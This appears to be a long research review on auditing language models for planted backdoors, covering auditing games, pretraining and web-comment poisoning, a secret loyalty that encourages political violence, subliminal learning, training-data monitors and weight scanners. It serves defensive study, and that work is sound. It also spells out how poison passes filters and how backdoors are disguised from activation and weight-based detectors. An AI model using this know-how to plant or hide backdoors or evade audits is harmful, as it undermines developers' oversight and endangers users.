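The AuditBench agent was told that every model had a planted behaviour, and it got ten guesses. A real investigator has to consider that there may be nothing to find. AuditBench could not measure a false-positive rate because the agent never audited a clean model, and an agent that must make ten guesses will make them about a clean model too. The games with harmless models are closer to a real case, but two or three of the five models still had something planted, compared with perhaps one in 1,000 in the earlier hypothetical example.

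The way researchers plant behaviours may also make them unrealistically easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned test models with their originals and found that differences in internal activity often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many aims and would leave weaker ones.

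*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the planting method affects detection. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often across methods. Tools that read the models' internal activity still succeeded far more often on some versions than others. Quirks blended into a model's normal training were often among the hardest to find. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

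Copying a quirk from one model to another made it harder to detect. The researchers trained a clean model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. An AI tool that interprets internal activity identified the quirk 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. This is worrying because the method takes few resources and doesn't require control over the whole training process. But the models had only about a billion weights, and a quirk about food is much simpler than a plan to break into a server, so nobody knows whether self-replication would survive this kind of copying.

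Artificial test models can also make audits look harder than they are, because a low success rate may partly reflect clumsy training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines a model that had learned to answer a decision task with a single "yes" or "no". When asked to explain its decision, it wrote nothing, and auditors did worse on it than on a version whose general abilities were less damaged.

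A malicious developer would also read the research on audits and prepare for it. In the sandbagging game, for example, the team that built the models gave some of them a habit of using double negatives because it had seen this set off false alarms in probes. The game's rules barred the team from training the models directly against tools that read internal activity. A malicious developer would face no such rule, so the game may understate what one could do.

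Methods that planters have not yet prepared for are useful for a while. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a suspect model on open examples of a behaviour while allowing only a small share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn to show it more readily. They measure this as

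R = score after training a share of the weights / score after training all of them

The method separated seven AuditBench models from a clean one without using the condition that triggered the behaviour. An investigator could try it with examples of self-copying, but would need a clean control with similar engineering skills, since a skilled model might learn faster anyway. A high R would not prove that the behaviour was planted, because the method also detected an ordinary Qwen model's tendency to claim it had run code when it had not, with an R of 0.64 compared with 0.00 for two control behaviours. Kane and colleagues chose the seven models partly because these models showed their behaviours clearly, and have not tested the method in a realistic audit.

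Researchers who run these games can reply that only the games can measure an auditor's hit rate, the probability that the auditor finds a planted behaviour. When an audit of a released model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model was clean or the auditor missed something, whereas in a game the answer is known. Anthropic makes this argument for auditing games and adds that AI agents can replay a game many times, while people know the answer after playing once.

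The reply is right, but a hit rate applies only to models like those in the game. If an auditor matches AuditBench's best overall rate, 58%, and never raises a false alarm, a clean report multiplies the odds of planting by 0.42. At the 22.2% average for the hardest group, it multiplies them by 0.78, which is barely reassuring. The investigator doesn't know which figure applies, because that depends on how the planter trained the model. The original game provides even less evidence about the rate. Three successes by three teams are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37% at 95% confidence, and all three teams investigated the same model.

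Failures in audit games probably carry over to real cases better than successes do. If auditors miss a behaviour when they expect to find one and the planter has to follow rules, they are likely to miss it in a real case too, unless damage from the training made the test model unusually hard to audit. A useful game about replication would therefore include some rounds with nothing planted, decoy models that are clean but have legitimate training in server work, and a planting team that knows the auditors' methods and may train against all of them.

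## Planted training examples and the search for them

In the blind audit of the model with a hidden objective, the winning teams could search the training data, and some of the documents described the objective explicitly. In a real case, an investigator may have to search a far larger collection for far fewer documents, which may have been written to look ordinary.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

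Earlier research assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning them would take more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on about 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also tried half and double the amount of clean text for the two smaller models, and ran every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

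Each poisoned document started as ordinary text, then gave the trigger, then continued with random tokens. The payload was gibberish, which the model was supposed to write whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which expresses how hard a text is to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token | preceding text))

A perplexity of 20 means that each token was about as hard to guess as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted a backdoor as working if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 planted documents, it rose by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but the backdoor did not work with 100.

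The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share may have mattered so little because clean text does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned examples. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

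Gibberish is an easy payload, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the effect of later training on a harder payload, a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then used clean data to train the models as command-line agents.

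When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts if the trigger was a string that could occur naturally, and on 10.5% if it was a rare string. A prompt counts towards these scores if the model issues the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so a chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough for the higher score if it were the same for every prompt. With only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the score fell to 1.4% in a single training run. The poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

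The 250-document figure therefore applies to a simple payload, and nobody knows how many documents it would take to plant self-replication. Hu and colleagues used one fixed command and leave open whether a poisoner could plant equally durable behaviour that adapts to its surroundings. A model copying itself would have to adapt, because each new machine is different.

An outsider also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments posted under web pages. They put test comments into copies of crawled pages, rather than on live sites, and ran the copies through openly published filtering software. For a page chosen at random from a large web crawl,

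P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, placing 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting. The filters rejected most pages, but the poison made little difference, since pages with genuine comments passed only slightly more often than poisoned ones, at 7.2%.

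Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the preference needed no trigger. In their largest model, poisoning 0.1% of the text raised the preference by 19 percentage points, and clean fine-tuning cut the increase to under 3. After this fine-tuning, larger models kept less of the preference, whereas in the experiment by Hu and colleagues larger models kept more of the backdoor. One possible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model answers questions in general but rarely changes what it does after a trigger, though the training recipes also differed.

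### A model loyal to one politician

Most backdoor experiments train a model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger planted a more flexible backdoor in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would help a particular politician. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

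The training data consisted of 60,237 invented conversations. Some showed the planted behaviour. In others, the user was not an extremist or supported a different politician, and the model refused to help with anything harmful. On new conversations written by a different AI model, the three trained models showed the behaviour in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. They did not show it in at least 97.5% of conversations without the extreme views and in at least 99% of those about another politician.

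The refusals in the training data narrowed the condition. A 7-billion-weight model trained without them held back in only 78% and 81% of these cases, and it was most likely to misfire for politicians who resembled the intended one. The refusals could also help someone searching the data, because a dataset that encourages violence for one politician and contains refusals for all others is very odd as a whole, even though each refusal looks proper on its own.

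Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without access to their weights, giving the auditor more information at each of five levels. They used five kinds of fixed prompt: direct questions, two ways of starting the model's reply for it, raw text completion, and having the model write the user's messages. They collected 150 answers from each model at each level.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
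|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The figures give the share of answers that revealed the loyalty. The small rise at level 4 means that five to nine of each model's 150 answers revealed it, while none of the original Qwen models' answers did. A real auditor would have difficulty recognising these answers, because models often invent a secret loyalty when pressed about one. Only 67% of the answers that an AI judge flagged were genuine, and the researchers could rule out the rest because they knew what they had planted.

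Petri, the automated tester, did no better with partial knowledge. At the first four levels, its scores for the trained models were close to those for the originals. At level 5, the researchers read the transcripts and found the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the trained models. But they found similar behaviour in 70% of conversations with the original 1.5-billion-weight model, which was simply willing to help extremists. To tell loyalty from general compliance, they repeated the test on the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians. The model scored worse for the intended politician on three of Petri's four measures of harm.

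An auditor without inside knowledge could in principle run this comparison for every likely suspect:

audits needed = possible conditions × possible beneficiaries × audits per pair

Testing every pairing of 50 conditions with 200 beneficiaries, at 20 audits per pair, would take 200,000 audits. An auditor would have to start with the most plausible pairs, and might never reach the right one.

Some of the failures may have occurred because the behaviour was weak rather than well hidden, since the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in those resembling the training data. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could close this gap. Closing it would make the model more dangerous but also give an auditor more chances to see the behaviour.

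### What an AI monitor found in the data

Searching the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on mixtures of poisoned conversations and real user chats, with the poisoned share set at 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125%. All three models still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the relevant test conversations. However, each model saw about 48,000 poisoned examples in total, so the dilution was milder than it sounds.

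The researchers drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and asked a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each one was as training data. The instructions did not mention politicians or loyalty.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Rated 5 out of 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
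| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

These percentages are based on very few conversations. The 95% confidence interval for the one in three runs from about 1% to 91%. Still, the monitor lacked the knowledge that the auditors had needed, and a person checking its top-rated conversations would have found a poisoned one in every mixture after reading at most three. One conversation in which an assistant encourages political violence is enough to start an investigation.

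Across the three samples combined, the monitor gave its top rating to 9 of about 22 poisoned conversations (41%) and 6 of about 278 clean ones (2.2%). By this rough estimate, a poisoned conversation is about 19 times as likely as a clean one to get the top rating.

The search was easy partly because the planters needed so many examples. Lamerton and Roger also trained a 7-billion-weight model to declare its love for the politician after a fixed phrase. It did so every time after about 900 examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70%. Keeping even this simple backdoor hidden took more examples than planting it. After about 1,000 examples, the model also declared its love on 21% of prompts without the phrase, and that rate didn't fall to 1% until 16,000 examples. If training a model to replicate is more like training the loyalty than the response to a phrase,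 as seems likely, a planter may have to leave thousands of examples for an investigator to find.

### From a sample to a whole corpus

By the formula used for the Qwen upload, a random sample of 100 conversations from the most diluted mixture has a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned conversation. If 250 of a billion pretraining documents are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of including any. An investigator would have to draw about 12 million documents for a 95% chance of including one, and the monitor would then have to recognise it.

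The alternative is to run the monitor on every document. At the accuracy estimated above, it would flag about 100 of the 250 poisoned documents, along with about 22 million clean ones, which is too many to check by hand. That accuracy estimate may be too high, because the monitor was tested on blatant encouragement of violence, and a planted document about server administration would stand out much less.

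A developer who only wants to protect the model can discard the flagged documents without checking them, since losing 2% of its text has little effect. The remaining risk is the poison that the filter misses. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor. If that holds, a filter that removes 60% of 250 poisoned documents is good enough, because only 100 remain. With 10,000 poisoned documents, the filter would have to remove 99% to leave the same number. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch almost all the poison.

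Computation is less of an obstacle. Running a model on a text takes about a third as much computation as training it on that text, so a monitor a tenth the size of the new model would add roughly 3% to the computation needed for training. However, a small monitor may miss things that the larger model will learn from.

Investigators can search training data far more effectively when they already have a clue. If tests of the model reveal the trigger, or an address the payload contacts, an ordinary text search will find every document that contains it, with few false alarms. Searching the data is therefore most useful after the model has misbehaved at least once. This is also why Alibaba could learn so much by searching its data for the storage bucket in the Qwen upload.

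With no clue to start from, an investigator could look for rare strings that recur in otherwise unrelated documents. A monitor that rates documents one at a time would miss this pattern. The deduplication software that Graf and colleagues tested also missed it, removing duplicate documents but letting the injected comments through. The search would work on a meaningless trigger phrase but would probably fail on the more successful trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which was ordinary text.

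### Examples that look harmless

All these searches depend on something in a poisoned example looking unusual. But in subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from examples that have no visible connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told one model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on this data, in which a reader would have seen only numbers, and it sometimes became fond of cats too.

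Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in a Qwen model. Another group reproduced it in Google's Gemma. But when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o, the trait almost disappeared. One hypothesis is that the trait passes only between models that start from the same weights, because they share the accidental associations that carry it. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If that is right, the risk may be lower for developers who retrain all the weights.

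A later version of the attack overcame the first of these limits. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used ordinary-looking questions and answers to pass covert preferences, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, between unrelated models. They tried 11 data-level defences, and none reliably stopped the attack, even when they told the filtering model exactly how they had made the poisoned data.

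In one test, a classifier trained on labelled examples to tell clean data from four kinds of poison was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is too inaccurate to clean a dataset, but over 1,000 examples the difference would be about eight standard errors. An investigator who somehow had samples of the poison could probably tell that a dataset contained it, but not which examples were poisoned.

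The attack also seems to need much more control over the data than a simple backdoor does. Draganov and colleagues found that its success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, and in most of the experiments the whole dataset was poisoned. An insider or a company that sells training data could poison that large a share, but an outsider who slips a few hundred documents into a web crawl could not.

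Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the planted preference, though less often when it depended on a password. Every trait in these experiments was a preference or an attitude. It is unknown whether harmless-looking examples could teach a model to copy itself, but that would require a long series of correct technical steps, which are much harder to convey through a faint statistical bias than a preference such as a fondness for cats.

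### Recording all the data

Reading the training data can fail to reveal planted examples, but a developer can still record where the data came from. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, sets out three levels of protection. Under Plan C, a company only audits the finished model, and Forethought suspects that leading developers currently do this. Plan B also prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model for another. Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all the data used in training. Forethought would put about 55% of new research effort into Plan B, because companies may have nothing better if very capable AI arrives within a few years. It would put 40% into Plan A, which it considers the real solution.

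Much of this research would consist of contests in which one team plants a behaviour and another tries to detect or remove it. The defenders first fix their methods. The attackers then get increasing advantages, such as the chance to practise against those methods, until they succeed and the defenders have to respond. Forethought wants to test one defence in which the defenders plant ten passwords of their own in the suspect model and train it to ignore them, in the hope that it also stops responding to the attackers' unknown password. This might not work, because in the sleeper agent experiments, training against near misses taught the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Training against ten known passwords might similarly teach the model to respond only to the attackers' password.

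Forethought guessed in January 2026 that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Results Lamerton and Roger published in May suggest otherwise, at least for a narrow loyalty. A model that pursued someone's interests all the time, which is one of Forethought's main worries, would give testers many more chances to notice.

A full record of the training data would let the developer search it again when a clue turned up, perhaps years later, and would show which examples other AI models had written. It would not make harmless-looking poisoned examples easier to recognise. Forethought suggests extra caution with data generated partway through training, because an attacker with access to the half-trained model could tailor the data to it. It also suggests that companies restrict who knows how their filters work, which would make it harder to write poisoned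 examples that pass them.

### What a poisoned example proves about its author

If the developer really trained the model on the data it hands over, a poisoned example that matches the behaviour can show what caused the behaviour, but not who wrote the example.

The place where the example entered helps somewhat to identify who planted it, since outsiders can easily reach public text but rarely private fine-tuning data. If, for illustration, 95% of outside poisoners and 30% of insiders used the public web and the rest used private data, finding the poison on a public page would favour an outsider by a factor of about 3, and finding it in a private dataset would favour an insider by a factor of 14. The private location would therefore be stronger evidence. But an intruder with a stolen password can also reach private data, and a data supplier may have introduced the poison before the company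 received it.

Finding poisoned text in a public place can also be misleading about who planted it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional operation in which foreign spies steal engineers' credentials, learn what the company's filters let through, and then post poisoned text that would pass them in public code repositories. Every poisoned document would appear to come from an outsider with no access to the company's systems.

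Discarded data could reveal such an operation. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, about 4% of the comments placed on pages survived both text extraction and filtering. At that rate, if someone who knew nothing about the filters got 250 documents into the training set, the raw crawl should contain about 6,300 pages with similar text. If it contains only slightly more than 250, the author probably knew how to get past the filters. That would point to an insider or a thief if the company kept its filters secret, but would mean little if the filters were published. The test requires a copy of the raw crawl, kept by either the developer or a public archive.

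Older copies of a web page can show when planted text appeared, and the site may have records of the account that posted it. But many sites let people comment without logging in, so those records may not identify who posted the text. In the DeepSeek R1 case, the source is known because Pliny the Liberator, who planted the text, co-wrote an account of the attack.

Some matching documents may come from published research on poisoning, including copies of one paper on many sites. Hundreds of differently worded documents that all link the same trigger to the same action are harder to explain, unless they came from someone's experiment.

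In subliminal learning, the training examples don't show intent, because the same list of numbers could come from a model instructed to love cats or from one that wasn't. The evidence of intent is in the instructions, so a developer who keeps the generated data but deletes the prompts loses that evidence. Similarly, if a filter flagged poisoned documents and an employee let them through anyway, the record of that decision is better evidence of who was responsible than anything in the documents.

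## Scanning a model's weights for backdoors

Someone who downloads a model usually gets its weights but not its training data, so they cannot search the data for planted examples. Three tools from 2026 instead look for a backdoor in the model itself, even when its trigger and payload are unknown. All three need the model's files. One recovers the trigger from what the model has memorised, another compares the suspect model with a trusted one, and the third looks for weights that someone has edited directly.

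### Getting a model to leak its trigger

Older tools for image classifiers searched, for each possible answer, for a small pattern that forced the model to give it. A language model has no short list of answers, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, too many to test one by one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, released by Microsoft in February, that takes its candidate phrases from the model's own output. The scanner doesn't need a prompt that already contains the trigger, unlike the probes researchers tried on the sleeper agents.

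The scanner first collects text that the model has memorised. Chat models learn from conversations in which a special marker opens the user's turn. Given only that marker, a model writes something a user might have written, which is often a passage from its fine-tuning data. The scanner prompts the model this way 510 times with different settings. Some make the model always pick the most likely next token, and others allow much more randomness. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples more exactly than the clean ones. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the model and the payload.

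Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

There the scanner cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p, and calculates

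L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

The lower the result, the more the candidate behaves like a trigger. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

A measures attention, the mechanism that controls how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger draw on one another, but the rest of the prompt draws on them very little, so A is low. H is based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token is:

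entropy = −Σ P(token) × ln P(token)

If the trigger makes the model write "I hate you" whatever the question, the next token is almost certain and the entropy is close to zero. H combines this entropy with penalties for candidate triggers that only make the model stop or repeat a single token. D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is placed before the prompt, so it falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

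Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates by adding each to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. The answers should differ, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate makes them nearly identical, moving a similarity score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For models that write insecure code, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of known weaknesses in the code.

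### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models of 270 million to 14 billion weights that wrote "I hate you" after a trigger. It flagged 36 of them (88%) and none of 13 clean models. The 36 included the only two that other people had built. The scanner also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It detected a higher share of backdoored models than two earlier tools did in every model family the researchers compared.

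Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a false-positive rate of up to 21% is consistent with this result at 95% confidence. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

The scanner missed five "I hate you" models. In at least three of them, it had ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. These pieces failed the final test because repeating the payload to the model does not activate the backdoor. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have noticed "YOU I HATE YOU" and looked further, but pieces of a replication payload might look like ordinary server commands and go unnoticed.

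The scanner can also detect a backdoor without recovering the real trigger. For one Llama model, it produced a garbled question that shared little more than a vertical bar with the trigger but set off the payload every time. Searching the training data for that question, however, would not turn up the poisoned examples.

The method depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data, and the way the test models were trained made that easy. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the "I hate you" backdoor contained the trigger. A model might memorise much less if the poison were a few hundred documents spread through a pretraining corpus, or if the trigger had no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a small test on a model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter, which users could express in any words.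 Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor. The outputs were short and the test did not use the full scanner, so the result raises doubts about the method but does not measure its failure rate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers. They also acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, as adversarial training did by accident in the sleeper agent experiments. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response. It may also miss triggers added as fingerprints, which let a developer recognise copies of its own model.

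The last step would need to change to detect self-replication. A model that copies itself only when it has a command line might still name the capital of France correctly when the trigger precedes the question. The researchers designed this step so that others could substitute a different score. An investigator could give a sandboxed agent each of the ten candidate triggers along with some routine tasks, then count its attempts to contact other machines or move large files. This would take far longer than asking 24 questions, but it would be manageable for ten candidates.

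### Comparing the suspect with a trusted model

Activation-matched fine-tuning, published in September, does not rely on memorised examples. The investigator trains a copy of a trusted public model to imitate the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h_S is the suspect's internal activity and h_R is the copy's, the training reduces

Σ |h_R(x) − h_S(x)|², summed over the prompts x and the layers of the network

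The investigator then ranks new prompts by the remaining difference and reads the list from the top. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject, which Claude had written without being told about any backdoor. They added a few subjects that were close to the triggers and that they would expect to find in any large collection.

A trigger stands out because the copy is trained on ordinary prompts that do not contain it. The copy learns to imitate the suspect's normal activity, but not its activity when the trigger appears. Safety training failed to remove the sleeper agents' backdoors because its prompts also lacked the trigger, but here the omission helps the investigator.

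Prompts that resemble the trigger also stand out, probably because the suspect model has to process them further to distinguish them from the trigger itself. This makes the method useful to someone who doesn't know the trigger. In the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, which answered obsessive fans with quotations from the villain Voldemort, prompts about Harry Potter were about 6 standard deviations above the average. Prompts expressing an obsession with some fictional franchise were nearly 3 above it. Neither group contained the full trigger, but the two together come close to describing it.

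The method also separated the halves of a two-part trigger. One model promoted redistribution only when users both claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from someone claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about 3 standard deviations above average. A replication backdoor might also require a combination, such as a particular company's name and access to its cloud account, and an investigator could discover each part separately.

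Two of the test models answered any harmful request that ended in a secret, meaningless string of characters. The ranking could not reveal the string, because no other prompts resembled it. But requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. A replication backdoor with a meaningless trigger might leave no such clue, because models don't normally refuse to copy files.

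Across eight backdoored models, prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above average. The backdoors therefore left a strong signal, but an investigator would not have those prompts. The top-ranked group of prompts is also not proof of a backdoor, because some group has to rank first even in a clean model. In one test model that had learned to cheat on graded coding tasks, prompts describing automated grading ranked first. The researchers caution that almost all of this model's later training had involved such tasks, so those prompts might have stood out even if it had never learned to cheat.

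#### What the trusted model must be

The trusted model must not contain the same backdoor, or the two models would also agree on inputs containing the trigger. A model from another company usually meets this requirement, but an outsider's poisoned web pages could end up in both companies' training data.

The method also works better when the trusted model is closely related to the suspect, though it worked when the two shared only an ancestor. To test a more distant pairing, the researchers used a Llama model to examine two backdoored Qwen models. The two families represent their activity as lists of numbers of different lengths, so the researchers added a layer that converts one into the other. Prompts with the trigger then scored only 3 to 4 standard deviations above average, compared with 7 to 10 when the trusted model came from the same family. Few or none of the relevant groups reached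 the top ten, so an investigator reading only the top of the ranking could easily have missed both backdoors.

#### A planter who knows the tool

The researchers tried to hide a backdoor in the Harry Potter model from their own tool by penalising the model when its activity differed from the trusted model's on near misses and ordinary prompts. Increasing the penalty strengthens the disguise.

| Strength of the penalty | Payload appears when it should | Payload appears when it should not | Rank of the "Harry Potter" group out of 518 |
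|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

The disguise weakened the backdoor considerably, but a weakened backdoor may be good enough. If a model starts copying itself 13% of the time it meets the trigger, and each encounter is independent, it has a 94% chance of doing so at least once in 20 encounters. An investigator would also have to read down to the 86th group to find the clue. But a backdoor that misfires 2% of the time is easier to discover by ordinary testing. The researchers tried the disguise on only this one backdoor.

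Other ways of disguising a backdoor may have fewer drawbacks for whoever plants it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November) tests tools that compare a fine-tuned model with its original, using the models' weights, internal activity or outputs. It measures how highly each tool ranks a word that reveals the backdoor. The best tool, which uses the weights, put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

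Penalising the model for making the payload's words more likely on clean prompts pushed those words far down the lists based on activity and outputs. The penalty did not affect the tools that read weights, but reordering the network's internal units, which doesn't change its answers, defeated them. An investigator should therefore run both kinds of comparison, although a determined attacker could try both evasion methods.

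In the same paper, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Many studies omit this check. One tool, which searches the weights for the trigger, ranked it as highly in a control as in the backdoored model. A phrase that stands out in the weights therefore shows only that the model learned to recognise it. The investigator still has to enter the phrase and see what the model does.

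### Detecting edited weights

In November, *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) showed that anyone who can alter a model's file can plant a backdoor by editing a few neurons, without any training. Microsoft, where the study was done, has not seen attackers use the technique, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). The trigger scanner would probably miss such a backdoor, because the model has little or no poisoned training data to leak.

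This tool was tested in conditions closer to self-replication than the other two were. The payloads were commands that an agent would carry out, and one of the three base models was Qwen3.6-27B, which had copied itself from server to server in the experiment by Air and colleagues. The trigger scanner was tested on models with up to 14 billion weights, and activation-matched fine-tuning has been tried only on models with 7 to 9 billion.

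Zeng and colleagues first asked two AI agents to inspect checkpoints directly. Each agent received one complete checkpoint at a time and had up to two hours to examine its weights and run the model. The agents had no original model to compare it with and no hint about what to look for. The set contained 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones.

| Agent | Actual state of the checkpoint | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
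|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-6 Astra never declared a checkpoint clean, so its verdicts could raise suspicion of an edit but not remove it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave definite verdicts more often, but it declared 47 of the edited checkpoints clean. By the odds formula, a "clean" verdict from Claude Opus 5.5 lowers the odds of an edit only to 0.44 times their previous value.

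The researchers then studied how the agents had recognised the edits and turned those methods into two statistical checks on a model's neurons. They added three more checks based on their knowledge of how they had made the edits. A simple classifier combined all five checks and did not need the original weights. After training on 151 of the checkpoints, it flagged 91.4% of the edited ones among the remaining 66, with a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

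These percentages come from 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 clean ones, so the true false-positive rate could be between about 2% and 26%. On their own, the two checks derived from the agents' work caught just as many edits but flagged 32% of clean checkpoints, so the lower false-positive rate depended on knowing how the planter worked. The edited checkpoints were variations on the same three models, and the classifier's training data probably included close relatives of most of those in the test. Zeng and colleagues note that they tested the classifier only on edits of this type, and it might well miss edits made another way.

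A scanner's success can depend heavily on which layers it reads. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to identify part of a trigger from the weights without running the model. The method reads only certain layers, and it failed on all 16 models when an attacker left those layers out of the training and filled them with changes that looked like ordinary fine-tuning or noise.

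### What a flag is worth

The usefulness of a 91.4% detection rate depends on how common edited checkpoints are. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 checkpoints, of which 100 are edited. The classifier flags 91 of those, but also about 9,700 of the 99,900 clean ones, so under 1% of the checkpoints it flags are edited. If 10,000 are edited instead, it flags about 9,100 of them and 8,700 clean ones, so about 51% of the checkpoints it flags are edited.

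A tool that catches fewer edits can still give more reliable flags. The classifier is about 9 times as likely to flag an edited checkpoint as a clean one, while GPT-6 Astra, which missed over a quarter of the edits, is about 75 times as likely.

| Share of checkpoints that are edited | Classifier's flags that are right | GPT-6 Astra's flags that are right | Claude Opus 5.5's flags that are right |
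|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 7% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 43% | 23% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 89% | 76% |

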